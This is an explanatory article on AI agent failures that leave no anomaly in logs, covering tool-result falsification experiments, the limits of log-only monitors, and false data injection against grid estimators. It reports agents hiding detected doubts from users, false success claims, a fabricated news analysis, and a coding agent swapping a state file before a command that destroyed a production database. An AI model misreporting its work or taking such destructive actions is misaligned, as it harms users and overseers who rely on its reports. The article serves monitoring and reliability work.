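# Detecting AI agent failures that leave no anomaly in logs or telemetry

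## What is an agent failure that leaves no anomaly?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a company database, and acting on what they return. Many of its failures are easy to notice because a tool returns an error message or the run stops halfway. In a *false-premise failure*, the agent makes a sensible query and draws the right conclusion from the tool's answer, but the result is wrong because the answer was untrue. The premise is the statement about the world that the agent's action relies on, and every step is correct given that statement. False-premise failures belong to the wider class of *silent failures*, which raise no error. They are hard to find because the system's routine measurements look normal.

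### What a run leaves on record

A language model only produces text. Ordinary code around it, the *harness*, runs the tool calls in that text and returns the results to the model. Usage of "agent" varies a little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus its harness, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating both together. Distinguishing the two is still useful because a programmer can write a fixed rule into the harness but can only ask the model to follow one.

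The *trace* is the full record of one run: messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Anthropic separates it from the *outcome*, the state of the world when the run ends. A trace may close with the sentence that the flight is booked, while the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. (Engineers who run web services use "trace" more narrowly, for the path of a single request through several services.)

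*Telemetry* is the broader stream of routine measurements a running system emits. Operators summarise the main measurements on dashboards and set alerts that call a person when one looks bad. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's book on keeping large services running, recommends prioritising four measurements: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how full the system is).

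Teams monitor agents in much the same way, with a few additions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for telemetry, lists what a tool should record about each agent call, including the operation, the model, the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and the reason the model stopped. The record includes an error type only if the operation ended in an error. Recording the messages is optional, so a team that keeps the defaults may have no text to review. Specialised platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse log prompts, responses and tool calls, but somebody still has to read them. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) gives the example of a model that returns a thousand correctly formatted responses in a row. Their quality starts to decline at the five-hundredth, but no infrastructure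 metric changes.

Engineers knew about this gap before agents existed. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes a web shop that is up 100% of the time but still unreliable, because a customer who clicks on black shoes does not always get black shoes in the cart. Google also counts a success response with the wrong content as an error, and says only end-to-end tests can detect it. These tests send a request through the whole system and compare the result with a known right answer, which usually doesn't exist for a live user request.

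### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company has an agent that reorders stock, and its instruction for one item is to order more whenever warehouse B holds fewer than 100 units. The agent requests warehouse B's count from the stock service, using the filter name given in the documentation, "warehouse". The service only recognises "warehouse_id", so it ignores the filter and returns the total for all warehouses, which is 400. Warehouse B holds 30. The response carries HTTP status 200, the standard code for success. Because 400 is more than 100, the agent reports that no order is necessary and stops.

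Latency, traffic and saturation are all normal, and the error count is zero. The agent's telemetry shows the usual model, an ordinary number of tokens and a normal stop reason. The full trace shows a question about warehouse B followed by a plausible number. Because the mistake is an order that nobody placed, the books contain no wrong entry either, and people first notice the problem when a shelf is empty.

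The company is invented, but agents can fail this way in practice. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes an agent that queries a catalogue for the number of samples that match two conditions. Because the documentation misnames one filter, the catalogue counts every sample that matches the other condition. The paper defines a *silent API failure* as a response with a success status that does not answer the request, and reports at least one in 11 of 15 public research APIs. The wrong response in the example is well formed and internally consistent, so inspecting it more closely does not reveal the error.

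### Three failures that resemble it

People often discuss this case together with three others that call for different remedies. The table gives the purchasing agent's version of each.

| Case | What happens | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | The service rejects the unknown filter, and an error line appears in the log | An ordinary alert on errors |
| Unfinished task | The run reaches its limit on turns before the agent decides anything | The missing decision |
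| False success | The agent reports an order that it never placed | A look in the order database |
| False-premise failure | The agent acts correctly on a count of 400, and the true count is 30 | The true count for warehouse B |

A visible error may do a lot of damage, but it is easy to find. For example, a simple text search would find the line in *Agent System Operations* (2026)'s sample refund workflow log that is labeled ERROR and has the message "Missing required field: refund reason code".

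Unfinished tasks are a little harder to recognize as failures, because an agent can look busy. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It sent the question to a different colleague and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Here too, the agent relied on a false premise, that Turner had received the question. The run is still easy to classify as a failure, because the agent never copied the code or started the server it was meant to start.

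In a *false success*, the agent reports that it completed a task when it did not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer about a $686 refund that is not in the database. Advani contrasts this with honest failure, where the agent admits that it cannot do the task or hands the customer to a human. Advani also sets aside 3,120 runs from one of the paper's two collections because the agent stopped without reporting any status, so it made no claim that could be false.

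Comparing the agent's report with the database reveals the airline agent's failure but not the purchasing agent's. The purchasing agent correctly reported that it placed no order, so its report matches the database. The false information was the earlier figure of 400.

False successes and false premises overlap more than the table suggests. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) construct runs in which an agent system has to update a particular record but picks up an outdated or wrong reference. The reference leads to a different valid record, and the update succeeds there. If the agent then announces "record updated", the run is a false success caused by a false premise. Some of Advani's false successes may well be of this kind, because the labels for the customer-service runs are based on the wording of the last message and the final state of the database, and neither shows why the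 agent went wrong. In Zhu and Pu's runs, a final check catches the mismatch because the benchmark specifies the correct record in advance.

### Where false premises come from

Tool results are the most obvious source of these failures, and they can be wrong even when the tool's code has no fault. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) edited web search results to give plausible wrong answers, such as naming Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. Across 14 models, agents repeated these answers in their final response 68% of the time on average.

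Documents and memory go out of date. An agent may store a correct stock count on Monday and rely on it on Friday, after the stock has changed. Even within one run, a failure can appear long after its cause. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an outdated memory record that the agent reads at step 3 and that leads to a visible failure at step 18. Wang and colleagues describe how a false assumption can enter through a retrieved statement, persist in memory, be reused by another agent, and finally lead to an action that changes an outside system. Conventional integrity checks do little to catch such errors because they confirm that a stored item hasn't been damaged since it was saved, not that it is correct.

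Sometimes the mistake is in the instructions. If the purchasing manager writes "warehouse B" but means warehouse D, the agent can do everything right, including the query, and still leave D empty. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004), a standard reference, calls this a specification fault. The system does what the specification asks, but the result is unacceptable to the user. The paper adds that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, through its consequences.

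The last source is deliberate deception. A thief in the warehouse might alter the stock count to hide missing goods, or a supplier might plant a false claim on a web page that the agent is likely to read. The agent is misled just as it is in the accidental cases, but deception is harder for a monitor to catch because the deceiver can adapt to the checks that a company introduces.

A model that invents a fact or misreads a correct tool result also acts on something untrue, but those runs don't count as false-premise failures here because one of the steps was wrong. The difference matters in practice. If the service returned 30 and the agent reasoned with 400, both numbers are in the trace, so a careful reader can find the mistake.

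### Gray failure

An older taxonomy by Avižienis et al. divides failures into signaled and unsignaled ones, depending on whether the system gives a warning. It also separates timing failures from content failures. The purchasing agent's case is an unsignaled content failure. The term "silent failure" can cause confusion because Avižienis et al. use it when a system delivers no output, whereas writers on agents use it when a system delivers wrong output without an alarm.

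Cloud computing has a closer parallel, *gray failure*, in which a component degrades while failure detectors report it as healthy. Huang and colleagues described it in 2017 and attributed most cloud incidents to it. They explained it by *differential observability*, meaning that the problem is observable from the application that uses the component but not from the detector. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) applies the idea to agents, drawing on incidents in a personal assistant that Wu runs over messaging apps.

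One of these incidents shows the gap between the two views. The assistant finished a task and wrote a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md, a file name that the surrounding software reserves. Whenever that file has any content, the software instructs the model to reply with a bare acknowledgement code if nothing needs attention, and another component strips that code from outgoing messages. As a result, every message from the user got an empty reply for 13 hours, even though each component worked as designed.

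The purchasing agent's failure is somewhat harder to notice. The user of the messaging assistant could at least tell that no answer was coming. The direct user of the stock service is the agent, which requested a number and received one, so it has no reason to report a problem. The person affected is whoever needs the item from warehouse B next week, and that person has no contact with the stock service.

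### How to score a monitor

A *monitor* is any person, program or model that judges whether a run went wrong. Its *detection rate* is the share of wrong runs it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct runs it flags. In one experiment by Dip and colleagues, a language model judge given the results of extra consistency queries flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without.

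Someone who has to act on the alerts needs a different number, the *precision*: the share of flagged runs that are in fact wrong. Precision depends on the *base rate*, the share of all runs that are wrong to begin with. Take a company whose agents complete 10,000 runs a day, of which 1% are wrong, and a monitor that catches 80% of the wrong runs and flags 5% of the good ones:

- 100 runs are wrong, and the monitor flags 80 of them.
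- 9,900 runs are good, and the monitor flags 495 of them.
- That makes 575 alerts, of which 80 are real, so the precision is 80 / 575, or about 14%.

In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*:

precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

A monitor's precision depends heavily on the base rate of faulty runs. A monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates as Dip and colleagues' judge would have a precision of about 86% if half of all runs were faulty, but less than 6% if 1% were. In the worked example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for half of the alerts to be real, with detection still at 80%.

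In the example, only 20 of the 9,425 runs that the monitor doesn't flag are wrong, so an unflagged run is about a fifth as likely to be wrong as a run picked at random. But checking all 575 alerts at five minutes each takes 48 hours of work a day, or six full-time people, who spend most of that time on runs with nothing wrong in them. Google warns that employees who get too many alerts begin to skim or ignore them, including the real ones.

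Many monitors give each run a suspicion score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers an alert. Researchers often compare such monitors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to the workload they create. The monitor in the example has an AUROC of 0.875 if its only scores are "flag" and "no flag", but six out of seven of its alerts are false.

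The 1% in this calculation is an assumption. A company can count its visible errors, but it can count a silent failure only after somebody discovers it. Wu concedes that the assistant's own record of incidents omits failures that are still silent.

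## How often do agents act on false information, and who notices?

How often an agent acts on false information depends on how often it receives any and how often it then relies on it. There is little data on how often agents receive false information. Dip and colleagues counted public research APIs rather than requests, so their figure doesn't show how often a working agent receives it. There is better evidence on how often agents rely on false information, from experiments in which researchers falsify a tool's results and count the agents that use them.

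### How often agents accept a false result

The 68% figure for web search in the previous section comes from an experiment in which Yang and colleagues gave 14 models three kinds of tool and falsified what the tools returned. For web search, they used 418 factual questions and gave each a fixed wrong answer, which was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one. A language model rewrote the search results to fit the wrong answer into the surrounding text and removed the right answer, even from the web addresses. The agents could reword their searches, but new results went through the same rewriting.

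The next tool was a sub-agent, a separate language model that does part of the agent's work. The agents had to summarise three documents, and the sub-agent's five-sentence summary of each contained one false main claim. In the false summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models), the transformer used convolution, an older technique, instead of attention. The last tool was a code executor, which runs programs that the agent writes. The agents used it for 300 arithmetic problems. Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half of the problems they also flipped the sign.

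They report two rates. The *adoption rate* is the share of runs with false tool output in which the agent used the false content in its final answer. The *override rate* is the same share, but only for questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The override rate measures misplaced trust better, because builders want agents to rely on tools for questions they can't answer themselves.

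| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These averages combine models with very different adoption rates. With the code executor, the rate ranged from 5% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60% for GPT-5.4 nano. But Muse Glimmer adopted 68% of the false search answers, so a model that rarely adopts false output from one tool can still often adopt it from another.

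Models adopt false results much less often when the error looks odd. Adoption fell to 12.6% when the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor. In the arithmetic problems, models adopted 56% of the wrong results that kept the right sign and only 15% of those with a flipped sign. The 35.5% average therefore understates the risk from errors that look normal, such as the purchasing agent's 400 units.

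Models also adopted false answers more often when the true answer changes quickly (77%), but they still did so 60% of the time when it never changes. For example, all 14 models can name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space earlier without going into orbit.

Larger models generally did better, though not with every tool. Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which had adoption rates between 49% and 59% and override rates between 33% and 40%. With 90 questions and one run per question, the test was too small to rank the four models: the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%. Newer models have also come out since. Still, the results make it unlikely that the problem only affects small, cheap models.

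A further test, on questions about long documents, is closer to the purchasing agent's situation. Agents received a sub-agent's report in which one decisive sentence was false, and they adopted the false answer 94.7% of the time. The purchasing agent has even less reason to doubt its tool, because a model's training data doesn't include today's stock in warehouse B. The override rate in this test was 91.9%, but that figure should be read with some caution. The models got about 40% of the four-option questions right without the report, so some of the answers counted as known were probably lucky guesses.

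Errors also add up when a task needs several tools. On 54 tasks that combined a looked-up fact with a calculation, six models averaged over 98% accuracy when the tools returned correct results. When both tools returned false results, accuracy fell to 26% if a sub-agent supplied the fact and 20% if a web search did.

### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents rarely report their suspicions, which makes monitoring harder. Among the search and code runs in which an agent adopted false content, only 4.2% of final answers contained a warning. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, and without it the share was 1.5%.

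Some of the models detected a problem. When Qwen3-235B in thinking mode adopted a false result from the code executor, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64%, but it warned the user in only 7%. In the search runs, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 59% of cases, and it never warned the user.

How general this is is hard to tell, because the Qwen models expose their full reasoning while the GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries. A conflict appears in GPT-5.4 mini's summaries for only 4% of the code runs. The "conflict" label also covers remarks about rounding and formatting, so it may overstate how often a model flagged the number itself as doubtful.

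Whether agents accept a wrong number seems to depend partly on where it comes from. Six models adopted wrong arithmetic results an average of 40.2% of the time when a code executor returned them, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same results in the prompt. The models could evidently do the arithmetic but deferred to the code executor. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the agents with the tool also had a different kind of conversation. There was no such drop for search results and summaries.

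Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of the error inside three models by training a simple classifier on their internal activations just after the code executor returned its first result. The classifier separated correct results from falsified ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.993 and 1.000. This could be useful where a team has access to the model's internals and the model can roughly work out the answer itself. The model can't do that for a stock count of 400, because it has nothing to compare the number with.

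Instructions helped a little. Yang and colleagues tried several on six models, and the table gives adoption rates for two of the instructions. "Verify" told the agent to check conflicting results with further tool calls, and "compare" told it to weigh results against its own knowledge and the task's constraints.

| Tool | No instruction | Verify | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 70.0% | 67.6% |
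| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 35.2% | 29.3% |
| Code executor | 40.2% | 30.4% | 31.2% |

When results were correct, the verify instruction barely changed accuracy. The compare instruction lowered accuracy on these results from 94.2% to 90.9% in search and from 68.1% to 63.7% with the sub-agent, presumably because the agents also began to doubt correct results.

Agents in the experiment had little way to verify search results, since a second search led to the same false answer. They could test the code executor by running a sum with a known result, which may be why the verify instruction helped most there. Attaching a "low reliability" label to search results had a similarly modest effect, lowering adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. In practice, such labels can't help much unless someone knows which results are unreliable. Extra training didn't solve the problem either, as the only method that lowered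 adoption in all three models it was tried on did so by less than five percentage points.

### When a faulty tool is worse than none

Since agents defer to tools this much, a bad enough tool could leave them worse off than having no information. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the prompt, the available actions and the number of steps the same, and changing only whether the tool returned correct evidence, wrong evidence or none.

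Their main test was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They scored answers by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, up to 100. They gave the agent wrong evidence by substituting passages from pages other than the one it had requested. They also used FEVER, a fact-checking test, and a set of school maths problems with a calculator, and scored both by the percentage of correct answers.

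| Test and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Wrong evidence | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

The break-even column follows from the other three. It is the share of runs with wrong evidence at which the tool stops being worth having, if each run gets either all correct or all wrong evidence:

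break-even = (correct − none) / (correct − wrong)

GPT-4o reaches that point much sooner than Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. It can answer more of the questions without a tool, so a working tool helps it less and a broken one does more harm.

The wrong passages in these runs were often off topic, which is a harsh test. But passages on the same topic as the question were also worse than no passages, with an F1 of 9.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Correct evidence later in the run did help. When only the early evidence was wrong, F1 recovered to 39.1, not far below the 44.8 for entirely correct evidence. The purchasing agent would not recover this way, since the stock service ignores the filter every time.

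Zhang and colleagues used models from 2024, most of them small, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to current agents. F1 also doesn't show whether an agent repeated the false evidence or gave up.

In their attempts to fix this, a prompt that told the agent to be sceptical brought only modest gains, and rejecting bad evidence helped only if the agent had a good answer of its own to fall back on. An agent often has one for a trivia question but has none for today's stock count, so there the sensible fallback is to stop and ask a person.

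Simple features of the first tool call, such as how many words the question shared with the returned text, predicted failures fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.8. But this method relies on the false evidence looking slightly out of place. If a question asks about warehouse B and the tool returns a total for all warehouses, that total shares as many words with the question as the true count does, so word overlap can't distinguish them.

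### Who notices

Experiments end when the agent answers, so they can't show how long a failure goes unnoticed in a real system. The best record of that is Wu's account of 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in the personal assistant from the previous section. The system had about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 automated tests of its code and 827 further checks of its configuration and behaviour. Wu included only incidents that reached the live system and went through a period when all automated indicators looked normal, and sorted them into five classes by how the error escaped attention.

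| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | 1 | A text-processing tool on the live Mac aborted on an invalid character, which helped to disable a monitoring script for a week |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | A provider's free quota ran out, but the alert only said "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
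| Fabrication | 4 | An error message turned into a false news analysis |
| Omitted step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | Nobody added a finished daily job to the schedule, so it never ran |

Wu calls the behaviour in the fabrication class *fail-plausible*: the system turns an internal error into fluent, false output. The clearest case began with a nightly job that looked for themes across about 290 notes:

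1. A malformed character in some text from the web cut a request short, and the server returned an error.
2. The logging code wrote the error message to the same channel from which the next program read its results.
3. The message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" therefore entered the cache as if it were a finding from the notes.
4. A language model, whose task was to connect the findings, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
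5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user in its routine digest.

There was no such crisis. The most important part of the fix was three characters that sent the log messages to a separate channel.

This is only partly a false-premise failure. The model received error messages in place of findings, but it also invented a crisis that wasn't in those messages. Most of the other incidents are ordinary software faults in which no agent acted on a false statement. Wu's study is therefore better evidence of how silent failures are discovered than of how common false premises are.

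The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest case, backups to an external drive failed because macOS denied scheduled programs access to it. Wu ruled out six explanations over several weeks. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, and the system recorded their empty output as normal, so the investigation was in effect relying on false information too. In Wu's experience, finding a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

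People reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of the failures. They noticed, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu then set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, and continued to find more failures this way than the automated checks did.

The checks were much better at stopping repeats than at preventing first occurrences. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could not have fully prevented any of them, while the checks added afterwards would block 13 from happening again. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of failure. A misnamed field had also caused 67 checks to run empty code for months and pass every time.

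The 70% is a rough share from a single system with an unusually attentive operator. Wu and Claude, Anthropic's model, classified the incidents without independent raters, and Claude also co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper. The selection rule matters even more, because an incident entered the collection only if the automated indicators had missed it for a while, so people were bound to account for a large part of the discoveries. The record also omits failures that are still undetected, so the longest may last more than 60 days.

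Human readers also might not do as well with false premises because the failures they caught often looked wrong on the page or lacked an expected message. "Stock is sufficient, no order placed" looks normal and leaves no gap, even when the stock count is wrong. A company with 10,000 runs a day also can't have somebody read them all.

Companies' estimates of what they catch are of limited help. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. While 85% said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, only 58% said they could reliably catch it. The 58% is hard to interpret because respondents can't count the cases they missed. The survey also asked about invented answers, which are easier to find in the trace than false premises.

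### Two incidents from 2026

Public incidents are a skewed sample because outsiders mostly hear about failures that broke something visible. The people responsible for two incidents in early 2026 have described what happened, and in both cases a false belief led to the damage.

In February the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, along with two and a half years of students' work. He described the events in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (published as alexeyondata). He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to operate Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Grigorev had left Terraform's *state file*, which lists the resources it manages, on his old computer, so Terraform treated the live system as nonexistent and began to build a second copy.

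Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old Terraform folder across so the agent could compare the two. The agent then replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform, and Grigorev did not notice. It next proposed a command that deletes everything in the state file, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler" than its previous method. Grigorev let the agent run the command because he believed it would remove only duplicates.

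The command deleted the database, the network and the automatic backups, as it was designed to, and completed normally. Grigorev found out when he opened the course site and it was down. Amazon Web Services restored the data a day later from a copy he could not see in his account.

Grigorev was wrong about the state file, but the agent itself had swapped the file, so the agent's failure was not purely one of acting on a false premise. Anyone who read the trace closely could have found evidence of the swap. Terraform can also list what a command will delete before the command runs. Grigorev now reviews every list by hand and runs destructive commands himself.

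The other case comes from Amazon's online shop. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the shop had four serious incidents in one week in March, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. Amazon said publicly that one of the recent incidents involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This is similar to the purchasing agent's failure, except that a person carried out the final step.

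Amazon did not say which incident it was or what the tool advised, so it is unclear whether the tool reported an old page correctly or also drew a wrong conclusion from it. Amazon maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed one engineer's error to spread too far. The advice could still have started the incident, and weak safeguards could have made it worse.

AI's role in the other incidents is disputed. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal Amazon document, and only the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents over several months. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the incidents it reviewed. Amazon is also the only source for the claim about the outdated wiki, although it has little reason to make that up.

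In at least one similar case, someone noticed the error in time. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code review company, described the case in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026). An AI assistant had written valid-looking code based on wrong assumptions about the company's own system. Loker thought the code might have passed a quick review, and said it would have taken down the live database.

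## Why can the log alone not settle whether a premise was true?

Loker noticed the wrong assumptions in that code, presumably from knowledge of the company's system that was not in the code. A monitor that reads only the log lacks that information. "Log" here means everything the monitor receives about a run, including the trace and the telemetry. The log can expose a false premise only if it would have been different had the premise been true.

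### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose the stock service recognises the purchasing agent's filter and warehouse B really holds 400 units. The agent asks for B's count, receives 400 and rightly places no order. In the original case, the service ignores the filter and B holds only 30 units. The agent sends the same request, receives the same reply and writes the same report, so the log is identical even though the decision is now wrong.

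A monitor that receives only the log gets the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same verdict. A monitor with a random element, such as a language model whose output varies between runs, may by chance raise an alarm in only one world, but over many runs it will raise alarms equally often in both. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper on the long-term memory of agents, proves a version of this for programs that verify stored memories. Any such verifier gives the same score to two memories that differ only in a detail it never receives. A larger model would not help, because it would not receive the missing detail either.

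The detection rate then equals the false-alarm rate, so the precision formula from the first section reduces to the base rate. If 1% of runs are wrong, 99 out of 100 alerts are false on average, so the company would do just as well picking runs at random.

### How far a log can separate good runs from failed ones

Logs of good and failed runs usually overlap without being identical. The *total variation distance* measures how much they differ. It is the largest gap, over all sets of possible logs, between how often failed runs produce a log from the set and how often good runs do. The distance is 0 if both kinds of run produce every log equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same log.

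The logs that a monitor flags are one such set. Failed runs land in it at the detection rate and good runs at the false-alarm rate, so the gap between those rates can't exceed the largest possible gap:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, use this standard result in a study of the checks that agents write for their own programs. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a paper on permissions that a user can withdraw from an agent, proves that the result also holds for monitors with a random element.

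This small example uses invented numbers and covers only the runs in which the purchasing agent places no order. We assume that the logs of these runs differ only in which of three ranges the returned count falls into.

| Count returned | Good runs | Failed runs | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 299 | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| 300 to 499 | 25% | 30% | +5 |
| 500 or more | 5% | 20% | +15 |

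Failed runs return high counts more often because the service adds up the counts from several warehouses. Flagging counts of 300 or more selects 50% of the failed runs and 30% of the good ones. No other rule gives a larger gap between the two percentages, so the total variation distance is 0.2. Flagging only counts of 500 or more selects 20% of the failed runs and 5% of the good ones. If 1% of these runs failed, precision is about 1.7% with the threshold at 300 and 3.9% with it at 500.

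No monitor can have a detection rate more than 20 points above its false-alarm rate. A monitor that caught 80% of the failed runs would have to flag at least 60% of the good ones. The monitor in the first section's example, which catches 80% of failed runs and flags 5% of good ones, is possible only if the distance is at least 0.75.

The bound covers everything the monitor receives, which Cao and colleagues point out includes records of earlier runs. These records can still help by increasing the distance. For example, a monitor with the history can flag a count of 400 as suspicious if warehouse B has never held more than 60 units, but the history adds little if B's stock regularly moves between 30 and 400.

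### Reading the log more closely

A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* limits what a better reader, or several readers, can learn from the log. If a summary depends on the world only through the log, it can't contain more information about the world than the log does. The same is true of a suspicion score, or of the majority vote of five language models that all read the same log.

More reasoning does not remove the limit. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the theorem to language models that receive evidence once and then reason in several rounds. The information their output carries about that evidence can't increase from one round to the next. The paper proposes rereading the evidence at each step. That can recover a detail lost in an earlier round, but rereading the purchasing agent's log would only show the same 400.

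Analysis can still help, because the theorem limits what a perfect reader could find in the log, and real readers often find less. A model that finds two conflicting numbers a thousand lines apart adds no information to the log, but it shows the operator a conflict they would probably have missed.

An LLM judge can seem to overcome this limit when it draws on background knowledge. If a search result names Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor, a judge trained on more recent news can flag the claim even though nothing in the log contradicts it. Its verdict then depends on both the log and a second source, its training data, which may itself be out of date or wrong.

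*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for judges that receive a fixed text. If a decisive fact is neither in the text nor in the judge's own knowledge, the judge has to rely on prior assumptions and may mark down a valid approach because it is unfamiliar. The survey covers judges that look for the missing evidence themselves, for example by querying a database or rerunning code.

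In an experiment by Dip and colleagues, agents without any safeguard gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of runs with a silent API failure. When a language model judged the results and the harness blocked those it flagged, the share was still 70.8%. It fell to 6.1% when the same judge also saw the results of extra queries to the API. The blocking was also unchanged, so the improvement came from the extra queries.

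### Readings that agree and are all wrong

A log may also contain several readings of related quantities, which a monitor can compare with each other. Electricity grids have long used this method. A control centre collects more meter readings than it has unknown quantities, and tests whether the readings fit together. In a simplified linear model of the grid, the readings are

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of unknown quantities, *z* the list of readings and *e* the list of errors in them. The matrix *H* describes what perfect meters would show for any *x*. The control centre computes the estimate *x̂* by *least squares*, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the readings and *Hx̂*. These differences, *z* − *Hx̂*, are the *residual*. A large residual indicates that at least one reading is bad.

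Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this test has a blind spot. Suppose the errors happen to have the form *e* = *Hc* for some list of numbers *c*. Then

*z* = *Hx* + *Hc* = *H*(*x* + *c*)

These are the readings that perfect meters would give if the true state were *x* + *c*. The control centre therefore estimates the state as *x* + *c*, which is wrong by *c*, and the residual is zero. If the meters also have ordinary small errors, the residual is not zero, but adding *Hc* does not change it. As in the two-worlds argument, a grid in state *x* and a grid in state *x* + *c* produce the same readings.

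In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually had to control only 10 meters to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. A real attack would be harder because the attacker would need to know the grid's current layout, which changes often, and reach well-protected meters. The linear model is also less accurate for large grids, and an experienced operator might notice something wrong.

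Accidental errors rarely fit the pattern this closely, since a broken meter's readings normally differ from those of the meters around it. But a shared cause can produce the pattern without an attacker. Suppose the company repairs its filter and keeps two ledgers of the stock in warehouse B, one for the warehouse staff and one for the accountants. A single barcode scanner feed fills both ledgers. It failed to record 370 units of outgoing deliveries, so both ledgers show 400 units when the true stock is 30.

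In the notation above, *x* is 30, *c* is 370 and *H* is a column of two ones, because each ledger should show the stock. The least-squares estimate is the average of the two readings, 400, and the residual is zero. If only one ledger had missed the deliveries, the readings would be 400 and 30. The estimate would be 215, each reading would differ from it by 185, and the test would raise an alarm. So the comparison detects a fault in either ledger but not a fault in the feed.

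### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses a similar problem in network engineering, where a program copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disk may return wrong data, software may copy the data incorrectly, the network may lose a packet, and either computer may crash. Saltzer and colleagues preferred one check at the end to trying to make every step reliable. B reads the copy back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short number that almost certainly changes if the file does) and sends the checksum to A, which compares it with the original file's checksum.

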